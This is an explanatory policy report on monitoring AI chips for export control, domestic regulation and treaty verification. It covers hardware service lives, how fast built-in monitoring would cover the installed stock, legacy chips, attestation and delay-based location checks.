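# Monitoring AI computing hardware that is replaced faster than the buildings housing it

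## AI computing equipment, its buildings and the reasons for monitoring them

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses the computers on which companies train and run AI models. AI chips, also called accelerators, do most of the computing. They are processors built for the arithmetic of these models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells or the TPUs that Google designs for itself. Engineers measure this arithmetic in operations (FLOP) and a chip's speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). People usually call both this computing capacity and its use "compute." Researchers have proposed that governments or other outside parties monitor compute, because training the most capable models takes many thousands of chips, and chips are physical objects that someone can count. Different proposals attach checks to the chip, the server around it, a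 network cable, the power supply or a wall, and these parts do not last equally long. An owner may replace the chips several times before giving up the building, and removing a part also removes any check attached to it.

A server holds several AI chips with their memory, along with ordinary processors (CPUs), storage and network cards. Nearly all of these components run firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device, and the maker can often update it after the sale. Servers sit in racks, which are steel cabinets with their own power distribution and, in recent designs, coolant pipes. Cables and switches connect the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one model. The surrounding plant supplies power and cooling. Transformers and switchgear bring in electricity, and in an outage an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), essentially a bank of batteries, carries the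 load until backup generators start. Chillers, pumps and fans remove the heat. The shell is the building's floor, walls and roof.

No single source gives a service life for every part, so the table below combines different kinds of figures. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lists depreciation periods in its annual report for 2025. These are the years of expected use over which it spreads the cost of its property. PwC's *Revitalising aging data centres in the era of Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, a consultancy's guide for buyers and sellers of data centers, gives the ages at which owners replace plant. The evidence for racks is indirect. ASHRAE's *Retrofit & Modernization Strategies*, guidance from a society of heating and cooling engineers, recommends replacing older cabinets with wider and deeper ones to fit AI servers, which suggests that racks are often replaced along with the equipment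 inside them.

| Part | Service life | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including AI chips | About 6 years | Depreciation period (Alphabet); other companies use 4 to 6 |
| Network equipment | About 6 years | Depreciation period (Alphabet) |
| Racks | No separate figure | Probably follow the servers (inferred from ASHRAE) |
| UPS batteries | 5–7 years | Usual replacement age (PwC) |
| Generators, transformers and other large plant | 15–25 years | Age at which end of life begins (PwC) |
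| Buildings | 7–40 years | Depreciation period (Alphabet) |

The range for buildings is so wide partly because company accounts use the term "building" loosely. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) explains that American accounting rules, unlike international ones, do not require a company to depreciate each significant component of a property over its own life. A single figure for a data center may therefore combine a concrete shell with pipework that wears out much sooner. Companies also revise their figures, as Microsoft did in July 2026, at the start of its 2027 fiscal year, when it lengthened the life of its data centers and offices from 15 to 25 years. CFO Dive reports that Microsoft's finance chief cited operating history and expected use.

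ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*, a Russian trade report, cites a much shorter estimate. A 2024 study by the Uptime Institute, an industry body, put the typical life of a data center at 10 to 15 years, with an average of 11.3. This is hard to reconcile with PwC's claim that 47% of the world's facilities are already more than 11 years old. New sites lower the average age in a growing industry, so this many old ones would imply longer lives. The 11.3 years may be the average age of data centers, not their average lifespan. The choice of lifespan changes how many generations of six-year servers a building would house, from about two over 11 years to about four over 25.

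Most of the money goes into the equipment that is replaced soonest. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that two-thirds of Microsoft's $41 billion of capital spending in the quarter to June 2026 went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs.

### How long an AI chip lasts

Arguments about how long AI chips last often confuse four measures: how long chips run before they break, how long their owner takes to write off the cost, how long they are good enough to train the most advanced ("frontier") models, and how long they stay in use for any purpose. These can differ by years for the same chip.

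The best-known evidence on how often AI chips fail is now dated. It comes from Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models, which described 54 days of training on a cluster of about 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, and Meta attributed 148 of these interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to the memory attached to them. Those 220 faults are equivalent to about 9 a year for every 100 GPUs. This rate reflects one company's experience with one chip model, early in its life and under heavy load. It also counts interruptions rather than dead chips, and some GPUs will have returned to use after a restart or repair.

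David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, also puts the yearly failure rate at about 9% for GPUs, and at 5% for CPUs, in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (Duffy, CNN, December 2025). He offers no data in the article, and his GPU figure is close enough to the Llama 3 figure that it may come from that run. If so, it does not independently confirm the Llama 3 figure.

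Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates how much computing capacity remains in service. Its estimates for Nvidia's Volta generation begin in 2017, rise until early 2021, stay level until late 2022 and then fall by about a quarter within nine months. Those for its successor, Ampere, fall by about 8% in the second half of 2024. The estimates do not distinguish broken chips from retired ones, and a drop as sudden as Volta's may reflect an assumption about chip lifetimes more than observations from data centers.

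The failure rate for current chips is uncertain, but even a rough figure matters for monitoring. At 9% a year, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 25 chip failures a day. Chips would therefore arrive and leave constantly between refreshes (planned replacements of working equipment with a newer generation).

Accounting life is easier to establish, since companies must disclose it, and it has changed often. Amazon extended the life of its servers from three years to four in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, compiled from Amazon's filings, shows increases to five years in 2022 and six in 2024, then a cut back to five for a subset of servers and network equipment from January 2025. Amazon attributed the cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and it added $1.4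 billion to the company's 2025 depreciation. Also in January 2025, Meta (2025) lengthened the life of certain servers and network assets to 5.5 years, which it expected to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that it sees a six-year life for servers and GPUs, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Microsoft has already contracted GPUs to balance costs*. SiliconANGLE also lists smaller firms that specialize in renting out AI chips, with CoreWeave at six years, Lambda at five and Nebius at four.

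There is a public dispute over whether five or six years is realistic. In late 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, accused the largest cloud companies of overstating how long their assets last to inflate their profits. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper is unconvinced. Accounting rules define useful life as the period over which the company reporting it expects to use the asset, so two companies with different replacement plans can honestly report different lives for the same hardware. A company that plans to sell its chips after three years should also subtract the expected resale price from the cost it depreciates, which narrows the gap in yearly cost. And a company that overestimates useful life must take the loss later, as Amazon did when it booked about $920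 million in accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment it had decided to retire early.

This is a good answer to the charge of fraud, but it does not show that the chips will last. Defenders of long lives point to old hardware still in use. Duffy reports that Nvidia's finance chief said GPUs shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilization. But Nvidia sells the chips, and those shipped around 2019 belonged to a far smaller fleet, from before the boom in AI spending. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, points to software that lets older machines run the latest models. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, grants that old chips still work but argues that this settles neither the accounting question nor whether the investment pays. A chip can still run after it becomes economically obsolete because a newer one does the same work for much less.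 The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, first appears in the Epoch AI series in early 2023. None of those chips has reached six years yet, so the dispute will stay open for some time.

Frontier training is the shortest of the four spans. The experts Duffy consulted put it between 18 months and three years. Bader estimates 18 to 24 months, followed by around five more years of inference, which means running finished models to answer users' queries. SiliconANGLE describes a similar sequence, with training in the first two years, real-time inference in the next two, and then batch jobs, where speed matters less, until year six. It expects accounting lives to settle nearer five years than six, and discloses that many of the companies it covers are its sponsors. Tim DeStefano, an economist at Georgetown, gives a lower estimate of economic life, three to five years, but thinks chips physically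 last five to ten. All of these are informed opinions, and none comes with a published record tracking chips from purchase to disposal.

For monitoring, a chip's total time in use matters more than its time in frontier training or its depreciation period. A chip that has left frontier training can return to it if its owner accepts longer runs and higher power use, and a chip computes just as well after it is fully depreciated. Total time in use is also the measure with the least public information. Rajgopal had to reconstruct Meta's fleet of AI chips from scattered public data, and he chose Meta because it had disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals. Depreciation schedules are at best a company's forecast of its own behavior, and they are a poor guide to the installed stock, meaning all the AI chips in service at a given time. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power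 of Nvidia's share of this stock grows by a factor of 2.3 each year.

### What new chips demand of old buildings

New AI chips can require changes to the building that houses them. Ranganathan and Vahdat, two senior engineers at Google, write in *Agile AI architectures* that each generation of AI hardware has had its own requirements for power, racks, networking and cooling, and that new generations are arriving faster.

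AI racks use much more power than traditional ones. ASHRAE gives 5 to 10 kilowatts per rack as the traditional design figure and more than 100 for modern AI training. PwC uses a much lower threshold for AI, 30 kilowatts, which is still nearly four times the average rack's load of about 8. The load from AI training also varies more. Servers in an ordinary data center are busy at random moments, which keeps the total fairly steady, but thousands of GPUs training one model speed up and slow down together, with brief spikes up to 50% above a chip's rated power. Air cannot remove that much heat, so engineers pipe liquid to the processors. The pipes and coolant add weight, and a full rack can exceed 1,800 kilograms, enough to collapse some older raised floors unless the owner reinforces them.

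Some sites cannot take such upgrades, or their owners decide the work is not worth the trouble. Operators quoted in Bisnow's *AI Is Making Older Data Centers Obsolete, Yet Upgrades Are Rare*, which appears to date from 2024, describe halls with cabling that will not connect to the newest equipment and plumbing that is too costly to replace. One equipment supplier spoke of "ghost towns", millions of square feet of outdated space that nobody leases, and said that investors find a new campus easier to finance than a refurbishment. He expected refurbishment to become more attractive once land and power for new sites ran short. PwC estimates that bringing old equipment up to future demands costs $4.8–7 million per megawatt.

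ASHRAE is more optimistic about reusing existing buildings. Its engineers suggest cooling the processors with liquid and using the old air system for the remaining 10–30% of the heat, and they think many existing sites could run inference workloads with modest changes. If they are right, the newest chips will tend to go into new or heavily rebuilt halls, and older buildings will hold less demanding equipment. Some chips may then move to another building partway through their lives, and a monitoring scheme that covered only the newest sites would lose track of them.

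Building shells and sites do outlast chips, usually by a wide margin, but the power feeds and cooling loops inside them, where a meter would sit, may change along with the chips. ASHRAE warns that the drawings of older facilities are frequently out of date and tells engineers to trace every breaker and pipe by hand. An inspector who relied on the drawings could therefore put instruments in the wrong places.

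### Why anyone would monitor this equipment

One purpose of monitoring is to enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other destinations, but smugglers have found ways around the rules. An enforcement agency would like to know where a chip is long after its sale, even if it has been resold and no longer appears in the first buyer's accounts.

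Another reason to monitor the hardware is domestic regulation. Some laws place duties on developers whose models take more than a set amount of compute to train, and a regulator may want to check the amounts that developers report. For this purpose, a trustworthy record of how the hardware was used matters more than where it is.

The most demanding reason to monitor AI hardware is to verify an international agreement. No treaty limits AI compute today. Proposals for one assume that rival states would accept limits only if each could check the others, and these checks would have to work even against a government with its own engineers and a motive to cheat. In this literature, the "prover" operates the hardware and makes claims about it, and the "verifier" checks those claims.

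Monitoring tools can be built into the chip, added to the equipment around it, or installed in the building. Inside the chip, a root of trust (a small hardware component whose keys and code the other security checks rely on) lets the device produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about its identity and the software it runs. Outside the chip, a verifier could install a network tap, which copies or records the data passing along a link, or put a server in a secure enclosure, a casing that reveals or responds to attempts to open or alter what is inside. Power meters and cameras would be installed in the building. Some of these tools are already sold commercially. For example, some AI chips include attestation to reassure cloud customers. But most of the tools are still designs or early prototypes when it comes to proving to a suspicious outsider what a data center has computed.

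Replacing hardware affects each monitoring method differently. A feature inside the chip arrives only with new chips. Legacy chips, those made before the feature existed, stay outside the system until they are taken out of service, unless someone can retrofit them, which means adding monitoring to equipment made without it. A camera on the wall stays in place when chips are replaced, but its images cannot distinguish one chip from another, and a new cooling system may block its view. Inspectors also depend on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets them rely on earlier findings without repeating them, and every repair or delivery could break it. The designers of a monitoring system can plan for some of this by making it easy to refit, which means replacing parts during its life while the system keeps running. They then have to decide which parts can safely stay in place for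 decades and which they should expect to replace every few years along with the chips.

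## How long monitoring built into new chips takes to cover the stock

If a government required a monitoring feature in every new AI chip from a certain date, coverage would start at zero and rise as new chips were installed and old ones retired. The industry is growing so fast that new chips would raise coverage much more than retirements would, and most of the world's computing capacity could have the feature within two years of the first shipments. Some unmonitored chips would stay in use longer than that. Engineers would also need years to develop the feature before the first shipments.

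### A formula for coverage

We assume that buyers add *g* times as much computing capacity each year as the year before, and that every chip retires after exactly *L* years. Epoch AI's series for Nvidia chips suggests a *g* of 2.3, and five years is a reasonable middle value for *L*. If buyers added 1 unit of capacity in the oldest year still in service, they added 2.3 units the year after, then 5.3, 12.2 and 28.0. The whole stock is then about 48.7 units, and the latest year accounts for 57% of it. So once all new chips have had the monitoring feature for a year, 57% of capacity has it. The share rises to 82% after two years and 93% after three.

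The same reasoning works for any growth rate and lifetime. Call the latest year's additions *A*. Buyers added *A*/*g* the year before, *A*/*g*² the year before that, and so on, so the last *t* years of additions form a geometric series:

$$A + \frac{A}{g} + \frac{A}{g^{2}} + \dots + \frac{A}{g^{t-1}} = A\,\frac{1-g^{-t}}{1-g^{-1}}$$

The whole stock is the same sum with *L* in place of *t*. Dividing the first sum by the second leaves the share of capacity that has the feature after *t* years:

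$$\text{share with the feature} = \frac{1-g^{-t}}{1-g^{-L}}$$

This holds until *t* reaches *L*, when the last unmonitored chip retires. If additions do not grow, owners replace the same fraction of the stock each year, and the monitored share is *t*/*L*.

A similar formula gives the fraction of the original unmonitored capacity that is still running. The survivors after *t* years are the chips that were less than *L* − *t* years old at the start:

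$$\text{original capacity still running} = \frac{1-g^{-(L-t)}}{1-g^{-L}}$$

The table applies both formulas to the example, with a no-growth case for comparison.

| Years since all new chips had the feature | Share of capacity with the feature | Original unmonitored capacity still running | Share with the feature if additions do not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 98% | 20% |
| 2 | 82% | 93% | 40% |
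| 3 | 93% | 82% | 60% |
| 4 | 98% | 57% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

After three years, 82% of the original unmonitored capacity is still running, but it makes up only 7% of the total because the total has grown about twelvefold. So much of it survives because additions more than double every year, which means that most chips on the starting date are recent purchases with most of their working lives ahead of them. If additions were flat, chips of every age would be equally common, and only 40% of the original capacity would survive three years.

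### Share and amount

A regulator who wants to know how much of the world's AI work runs on chips it can check needs the share of the stock that is monitored. So does a government asking whether a rival's unmonitored chips could keep up with everyone else's monitored ones. A government worried about models that might be dangerous whatever else exists needs the amount of unmonitored hardware, because training such a model takes the same number of chips whether they are 100% of the stock or 7%.

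Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, converts different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts cumulative sales by the makers covered at about 20 million H100-equivalents, more than half of them sold in 2025. If every chip sold from January 2026 had carried a monitoring feature, more than 16 million H100-equivalents without it would still be running at the end of 2028, on the formula's assumptions. That is enough for about a thousand clusters of the size Meta used to train Llama 3.

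The dispute over how long chips last hardly affects the share of computing capacity that is monitored. Epoch AI thinks a typical life is between three and six years. With capacity growing 2.3-fold a year, coverage after two years is 88% if chips last three years and 82% if they last six. Epoch AI likewise notes that in its own data, the last two years of shipments would dominate the stock even if chips never retired. Chip life has a much larger effect on the amount of unmonitored capacity. After three years, none of the original amount is left if chips last three years, and 92% is left if they last six. A policymaker concerned with the amount therefore needs retirement data, which hardly anyone publishes, as the previous section explained.

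### The formula against recent data

The growth factor of 2.3 covers Nvidia alone and comes from data that end in 2024. Epoch AI now estimates that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. With *g* at 2.5, coverage after one, two and three years is 61%, 85% and 95%. Epoch AI's previous estimate was a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, a period that includes 2023, when additions grew about sixfold. Using 3.3 instead raises first-year coverage only to 70% and third-year coverage to 97%. The signs that growth has slowed further since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

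The spread of a chip generation can serve as a proxy for the spread of a monitoring feature, because both arrive only with new chips. Nvidia's Ampere generation first appears in the Epoch AI series in the second quarter of 2020. Ampere and newer chips made up 49% of Nvidia's capacity after one year, 79% after two and 91% after three, while the formula gives 57%, 82% and 93%. The next generation, Hopper, reached 49% after one year and 77% after a year and three quarters, while the formula gives 57% and 78%. Both generations were behind the formula after one year but later nearly matched it.

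The formula is much less accurate for the amount of old capacity. It predicts that the capacity of chips older than Ampere would fall to 82% of its original level after three years. In Epoch AI's estimates, it rose by about 17%, from 8.0 × 10¹⁹ to 9.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, because buyers kept adding older chips for about a year after Ampere arrived.

Neither comparison tests the assumption about retirement, because Epoch AI models retirements too. It assumes lifespans follow a normal distribution with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, a compromise between two studies that reported very different failure rates. The mix of chip types is also uncertain, because Epoch AI infers it from known clusters that account for only about a fifth of Nvidia's data center sales.

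### Slow ramps, other makers and chips that move

The formula assumes that every new chip has the feature from the first day. If the feature came only with a new generation, the previous generation would stay on sale beside it. Hopper chips first shipped in late 2022, and Nvidia was still selling them in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Hopper sales rose in the quarter after Nvidia described the move to its next generation, Blackwell, as nearly complete.

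Coverage takes longer when older chips keep selling alongside new ones, as Epoch AI's sales estimates by chip and quarter show. Blackwell began shipping in the last quarter of 2024. After four quarters of sales, it accounted for 54% of all the computing capacity Nvidia had sold since 2022. If every chip Nvidia sold in those four quarters had carried a new monitoring feature, the feature would have covered 68%. An inspector checking individual chips would have found that only about 25% were Blackwells, because each one has the capacity of roughly two and a half H100s.

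Nvidia is also only one of several makers. Blackwell chips made up 54% of Nvidia's capacity but only 35% of the capacity sold by all the makers in the data. A feature in every maker's new chips would have reached 70%. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google and Amazon supplying most of the rest. If Nvidia alone adopted a feature and its share held steady, coverage would level off at a little over 60%.

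Chinese chips are the hardest for a U.S. rule to cover, because Huawei and Cambricon have no reason to follow an American chip standard unless China agrees to it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold the equivalent of 530,000 H100s in 2025, about 5% of the world total. Cambricon, a smaller maker, reportedly aims to sell 500,000 chips in 2026, up from about 110,000.

A global average can also hide gaps between countries. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If China received no chips with the feature, coverage there would stay at zero while the world average approached 90%. Chips also reach countries that their makers do not sell to. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this gap as consistent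 with smuggling.

Resale does not much change the share of global capacity that has built-in monitoring. Epoch AI calculates that if the average GPU spends three years in a data center before its owner sells it, second-hand chips make up less than a twelfth of total capacity, because the total has grown so much by then. But resale can extend the working lives of old chips, and it moves them from a few large companies to owners who may be harder to find. Even a twelfth of the stock would be a serious gap if most of it went to buyers who want to avoid monitoring.

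Growth may not last. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If additions grew 2.3 times a year until the feature became standard and then held steady, coverage would be 46% after one year, 64% after two and 75% after three. An international agreement to limit AI compute could cause such a slowdown. The agreement would depend on monitoring, but it would also slow the arrival of the chips that make monitoring possible. If it stopped the sale of new AI chips, coverage would rise only as old chips retired.

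### The years before the first chip ships

Coverage starts to rise only when the first chip with the feature ships. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report on monitoring and control features built into AI chips, estimated that development would take 18 months to four years and deployment another four years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to the most advanced AI development, has estimated one to three years for retrofits and two to five for new chips.

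The first estimate implies a total of five and a half to eight years. If MIRI's two to five years end with the first shipment, the formula adds about three more to reach 95% coverage, for a total of five to eight. The totals are close, but the estimates behind them are judgments, since nobody has yet designed and mass-produced a feature that rival governments would trust. Four years of deployment looks cautious next to the formula, which gives 98% coverage by then, but the extra time may be sensible given how slowly new generations replace old ones in sales.

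The lead time depends on what the feature has to do and who has to trust it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, in a series of three reports for ARIA, a British research funding agency. The design, still a proposal, would give each AI device an extra processor that could produce checkable claims about what the AI chip has done and will do. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes hardware built into the device from retrofitted hardware and from changes to firmware or software. A firmware update could in principle reach chips already in service, so the coverage formula applies only to the parts of a feature that need new hardware.

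The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), covers international agreements. Aarne and Petrie think an international body would start with an interim standard based on existing technology and work toward a permanent one. They doubt that existing commercial security would be good enough in the long run, because chip makers skimp on security testing to get products to market quickly, and their customers can't easily judge how secure those products are. Suspicious governments might insist on designing some components together from scratch, particularly the secure enclosure, since engineers know less about proving physical defenses correct than about proving software correct.

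Starting with an interim standard would begin coverage sooner, but coverage might have to restart from zero under the permanent standard, because chips built to the interim one would become legacy chips unless they could be upgraded. Coverage would also have to restart if someone discovered a flaw that a firmware update could not fix.

Delay also increases the amount of unmonitored capacity, because every chip sold before the feature ships lacks it. If capacity kept growing 2.5 times a year, unmonitored capacity when the feature ships would be about four times today's level if development took 18 months and 39 times if it took four years. Growth may well slow before then, but at any plausible rate most of the unmonitored chips of the early 2030s have not been made yet.

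### What to do about the chips already sold

One broad position on legacy chips is that governing new chips is enough, because the old ones soon make up a small part of the total and eventually stop working. The other is that governments should register old chips and then retrofit them or take them out of service.

The main support for the first position is the formula, which puts legacy chips at 5% to 7% of capacity after three years. An argument from Aarne and Petrie also supports it, though they do not hold the position themselves. Critics of compute-based regulation point out that better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less and less compute. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same improvements usually help larger models too, so developers with the most compute should stay ahead and can use their stronger models to build defenses. They conclude that international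 rules probably need to govern only the "ever-moving frontier" and need not hold the world below a fixed level of capability. If that is right, old chips matter less each year as the frontier advances.

If a model is dangerous mainly because it is ahead of everyone else's, old chips without built-in monitoring become less of a problem as their share of the stock shrinks. But if a model can help someone cause mass harm regardless of what rival models can do, better algorithms make each old chip more dangerous as it ages. Defenses against that harm would then have to arrive in time and reach everyone who needed them. A compute treaty would further weaken the case for relying on the shrinking share of old chips, because it would hold back the growth that makes them insignificant.

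Aarne and Petrie take the second position. They write that even if every new data center chip carried a flexHEG, large numbers of recent chips without one could still be used to break the rules. They propose a census based on chip makers' records and any existing government registries, and they hope owners could then send some of the chips back for retrofitting. Governments could also limit the size of clusters built from the remaining chips and tighten the limit if those clusters proved more dangerous than expected.

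The census is the most practical part of the plan. A few multinational companies hold most of these chips in a limited number of large data centers, and export controls already require them to keep records. Registering a chip costs little, so Aarne and Petrie would set a low threshold for registration. That would make it easier to extend oversight to weaker chips later if they turned out to matter. They concede that a census could not prove that there are no secret government data centers, especially where a government could press companies to falsify their records. They aim to reduce unaccounted-for compute to about the level of other minor sources, such as consumer graphics cards.

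Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming GPUs from monitoring, even though the best ones are not dramatically weaker than data center chips for AI work. They argue that large companies and governments could not use these cards at scale without intelligence agencies or inspectors noticing, and that recalling the cards already sold would be impractical. They accept that small groups would still have enough unmonitored compute to run or modify existing models. They would rely on police and intelligence agencies to deal with that, and on monitored chips to keep the most powerful models from being stolen.

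Retrofitting and withdrawal are much harder than registration. A retrofit has to work on hardware that wasn't designed for it, and withdrawal means persuading owners to give up equipment that still works. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's chief executive said the company sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. Epoch AI assumes that GPU prices fall by 30% a year, based on anecdotal reports, so one of these chips would be worth about $8,600 after three years. Buying back old chips gets cheaper the longer a government waits, but each purchase then removes fewer years of unmonitored computing.

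Registration, by contrast, is easiest while the chips are with their first owners and the sales records are recent, and it gets harder with every resale. Old chips' small share of the total is therefore a weak reason to delay a census, even for a government that never expects to retrofit anything.

The case for retrofits is strongest in the gap before monitored chips ship. If that gap lasted three years and capacity kept growing 2.5 times a year, the chips in service today would be only about 6% of the legacy stock when the first monitored chip arrived. Nearly all the rest would be chips that nobody has bought yet, including some that engineers are still designing. MIRI expects retrofits to take one to three years, so a retrofit designed only for today's servers could arrive when those servers were a small share of the stock. Designers would do better to plan for the next generation or two,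 and chip makers could help by leaving room for the extra hardware.

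## Identity, location and usage checks inside the chip

Recent AI chips already contain a unique secret key, one of the parts a monitoring system would need. The key lets a chip prove its identity remotely, and engineers can use that proof to build a rough location check with software alone. Counting or limiting what a chip computes is harder, and the stronger designs need circuits that no chip maker has yet produced.

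### How attestation works

Attestation begins in the factory, where the maker burns a private key into microscopic fuses on the chip. The chip uses this key to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but can't forge them. The maker also signs a certificate with its own key, stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.

When the chip powers up, its root of trust runs first. In a process called secure boot, it checks the maker's signature on the next piece of firmware and blocks anything unsigned. It can also measure each piece by computing a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered even one bit of the code. The root of trust stores these measurements where later software can't overwrite them.

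To get a report, a verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip combines that number with its measurements and signs the result with its private key. Since the number is new each time, the operator can't answer with an old report from when the chip was running approved firmware. The verifier then checks the chip's certificate against the maker's public key and compares the measurements with the reference values the maker publishes for each firmware version. If everything matches, the report came from a genuine chip that started up with known firmware.

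Most of this chain already exists on Nvidia's H100, which has fused keys, secure boot and signed reports, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 monitoring and enforcement mechanisms.

An ordinary attestation report doesn't show which model the chip is training, how many other chips are working on it, or where they are. Confidential computing could provide some of this information. It runs a program in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. A developer could run an agreed program there and give a regulator signed evidence of the result without handing over the model. Ansari lists claims that such evidence might support, such as that a model got a particular score on a particular safety test, or that total training compute stayed under a threshold.

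Ansari reports that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet cover workloads spread over several chips, but frontier training uses thousands. That claim comes from an earlier report on flexHEGs, and Nvidia had said its next generation would add the feature, so it may no longer hold for the newest chips. Similar technology also has a poor security record. Intel's SGX, which does the same job on ordinary processors, was broken by a series of attacks, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt. A cloud customer may accept that risk because the cloud company has little reason to attack its own machines, but a government hiding a training run would have a strong motive and physical possession of the chips.

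### Replacing a chip means replacing its key

Nobody can move a private key from a broken chip to its replacement, because a key that could be moved would no longer identify a chip. So for each replacement, the verifier revokes the old key, which means it stops accepting reports signed with it, and enrolls the new one. To enroll a key, the verifier checks the new chip's certificate, takes a first report and links the chip to a server and a site. At the 9% yearly failure rate discussed earlier, a site with 100,000 chips would need about 9,000 of these swaps a year. A refresh that replaced every chip would add 100,000 more within a few months.

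Revoking a key does not switch off the chip, so an owner could declare a working chip dead and keep using it outside the system. The verifier should therefore keep revoked keys on a watch list, because a new report signed with one of them would show that the declaration was false. A chip should keep its key and identity when it is repaired or sold to another monitored company, though a sale requires updating the owner in the chip register.

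Firmware updates cause a smaller version of the same problem. An update changes the measurements, so the verifier needs the new reference values before operators install it, or it will reject chips running legitimate firmware. The verifier also has to withdraw old values when someone finds a flaw in the firmware they describe. The method of exchanging and checking reports can stay the same for many years, but the keys last only as long as the chips, and the reference values last only until the next update.

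### Locating a chip by signal delay

A verifier can turn attestation into a location check by timing it. The verifier places trusted computers, called landmarks, in known places. A landmark sends a random number to the chip and measures how long the signed answer takes to come back. Nothing travels faster than light, and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip can't be farther away than

$$d = \frac{c \times \text{RTT}}{2}$$

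where *c* is the speed of light and RTT is the round-trip time. Light covers about 300,000 km in a second. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km of the landmark. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which tightens the bound to about 1,000 km. A verifier who suspects cheating should use the looser bound, since radio links carry signals at nearly the full speed of light.

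A chip that answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds can't be on Hainan, about 1,900 km away, or on the Chinese mainland. It could still be in Singapore or much of Indonesia. That may be enough for export controls, because the regulator mainly wants to know that the chip is not in China. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a chip would have to answer a landmark there in under a millisecond to rule out China.

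The round trip also includes the time the chip spends computing its signature, and each millisecond adds 150 km to the bound. The verifier could tighten the bound by subtracting a typical signing time, but if the operator found a way to sign faster than that, the chip could be outside the circle.

An operator can make a chip seem farther away, but not nearer, by slowing its answers. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that added delay enlarges the area where the chip might be, which is itself suspicious. To make a smuggled chip seem nearer, someone would have to extract its private key and put a copy close to the landmark, or tamper with the landmark.

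Even a secure check gets no response from a chip that is switched off or disconnected, and the lack of a response doesn't show whether the chip has failed, gone into storage or left the country. A successful check covers only the moment of the response, so the chip could be moved an hour later. A chip in Malaysia will also pass if a company in Shenzhen is renting it over the internet, because delay measurements help verify only the chip's location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, treats the location of chips, the identity of their users and the purpose of their use as separate things to verify.

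Replacement makes it harder to tell why a chip has stopped responding to checks. Chips fail every day at a large site, so some are always unresponsive. A smuggler could remove a few chips each day and pass them off as failures, unless someone inspected the failed chips or counted them as they left the site.

### Other ways to locate chips, and what they cost

Satellite positioning is an alternative, but its signals often can't get through data center walls, and a fake signal can fool a receiver, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* also lists geofencing, which restricts where a chip will work. Geofencing still depends on a location check, to which it adds a penalty. Inspectors can find chips that are switched off, which no remote check can do, but they have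 to travel to every site. That is a serious limit for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the U.S. agency that enforces export controls, which IAPS describes as having a small budget and outdated technology.

An earlier IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, judged delay-based checks the most promising method. Brass and Aarne estimated that several dozen landmark servers would be enough, and that setting up and maintaining the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. A later IAPS estimate, which appears in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is $2.5–12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year. The lower estimate must assume much cheaper servers as well as fewer of them, because three dozen at $25,000 each would cost $900,000 in the first year. That is plausible, since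 a demonstration on H100 chips used servers rented from Google.

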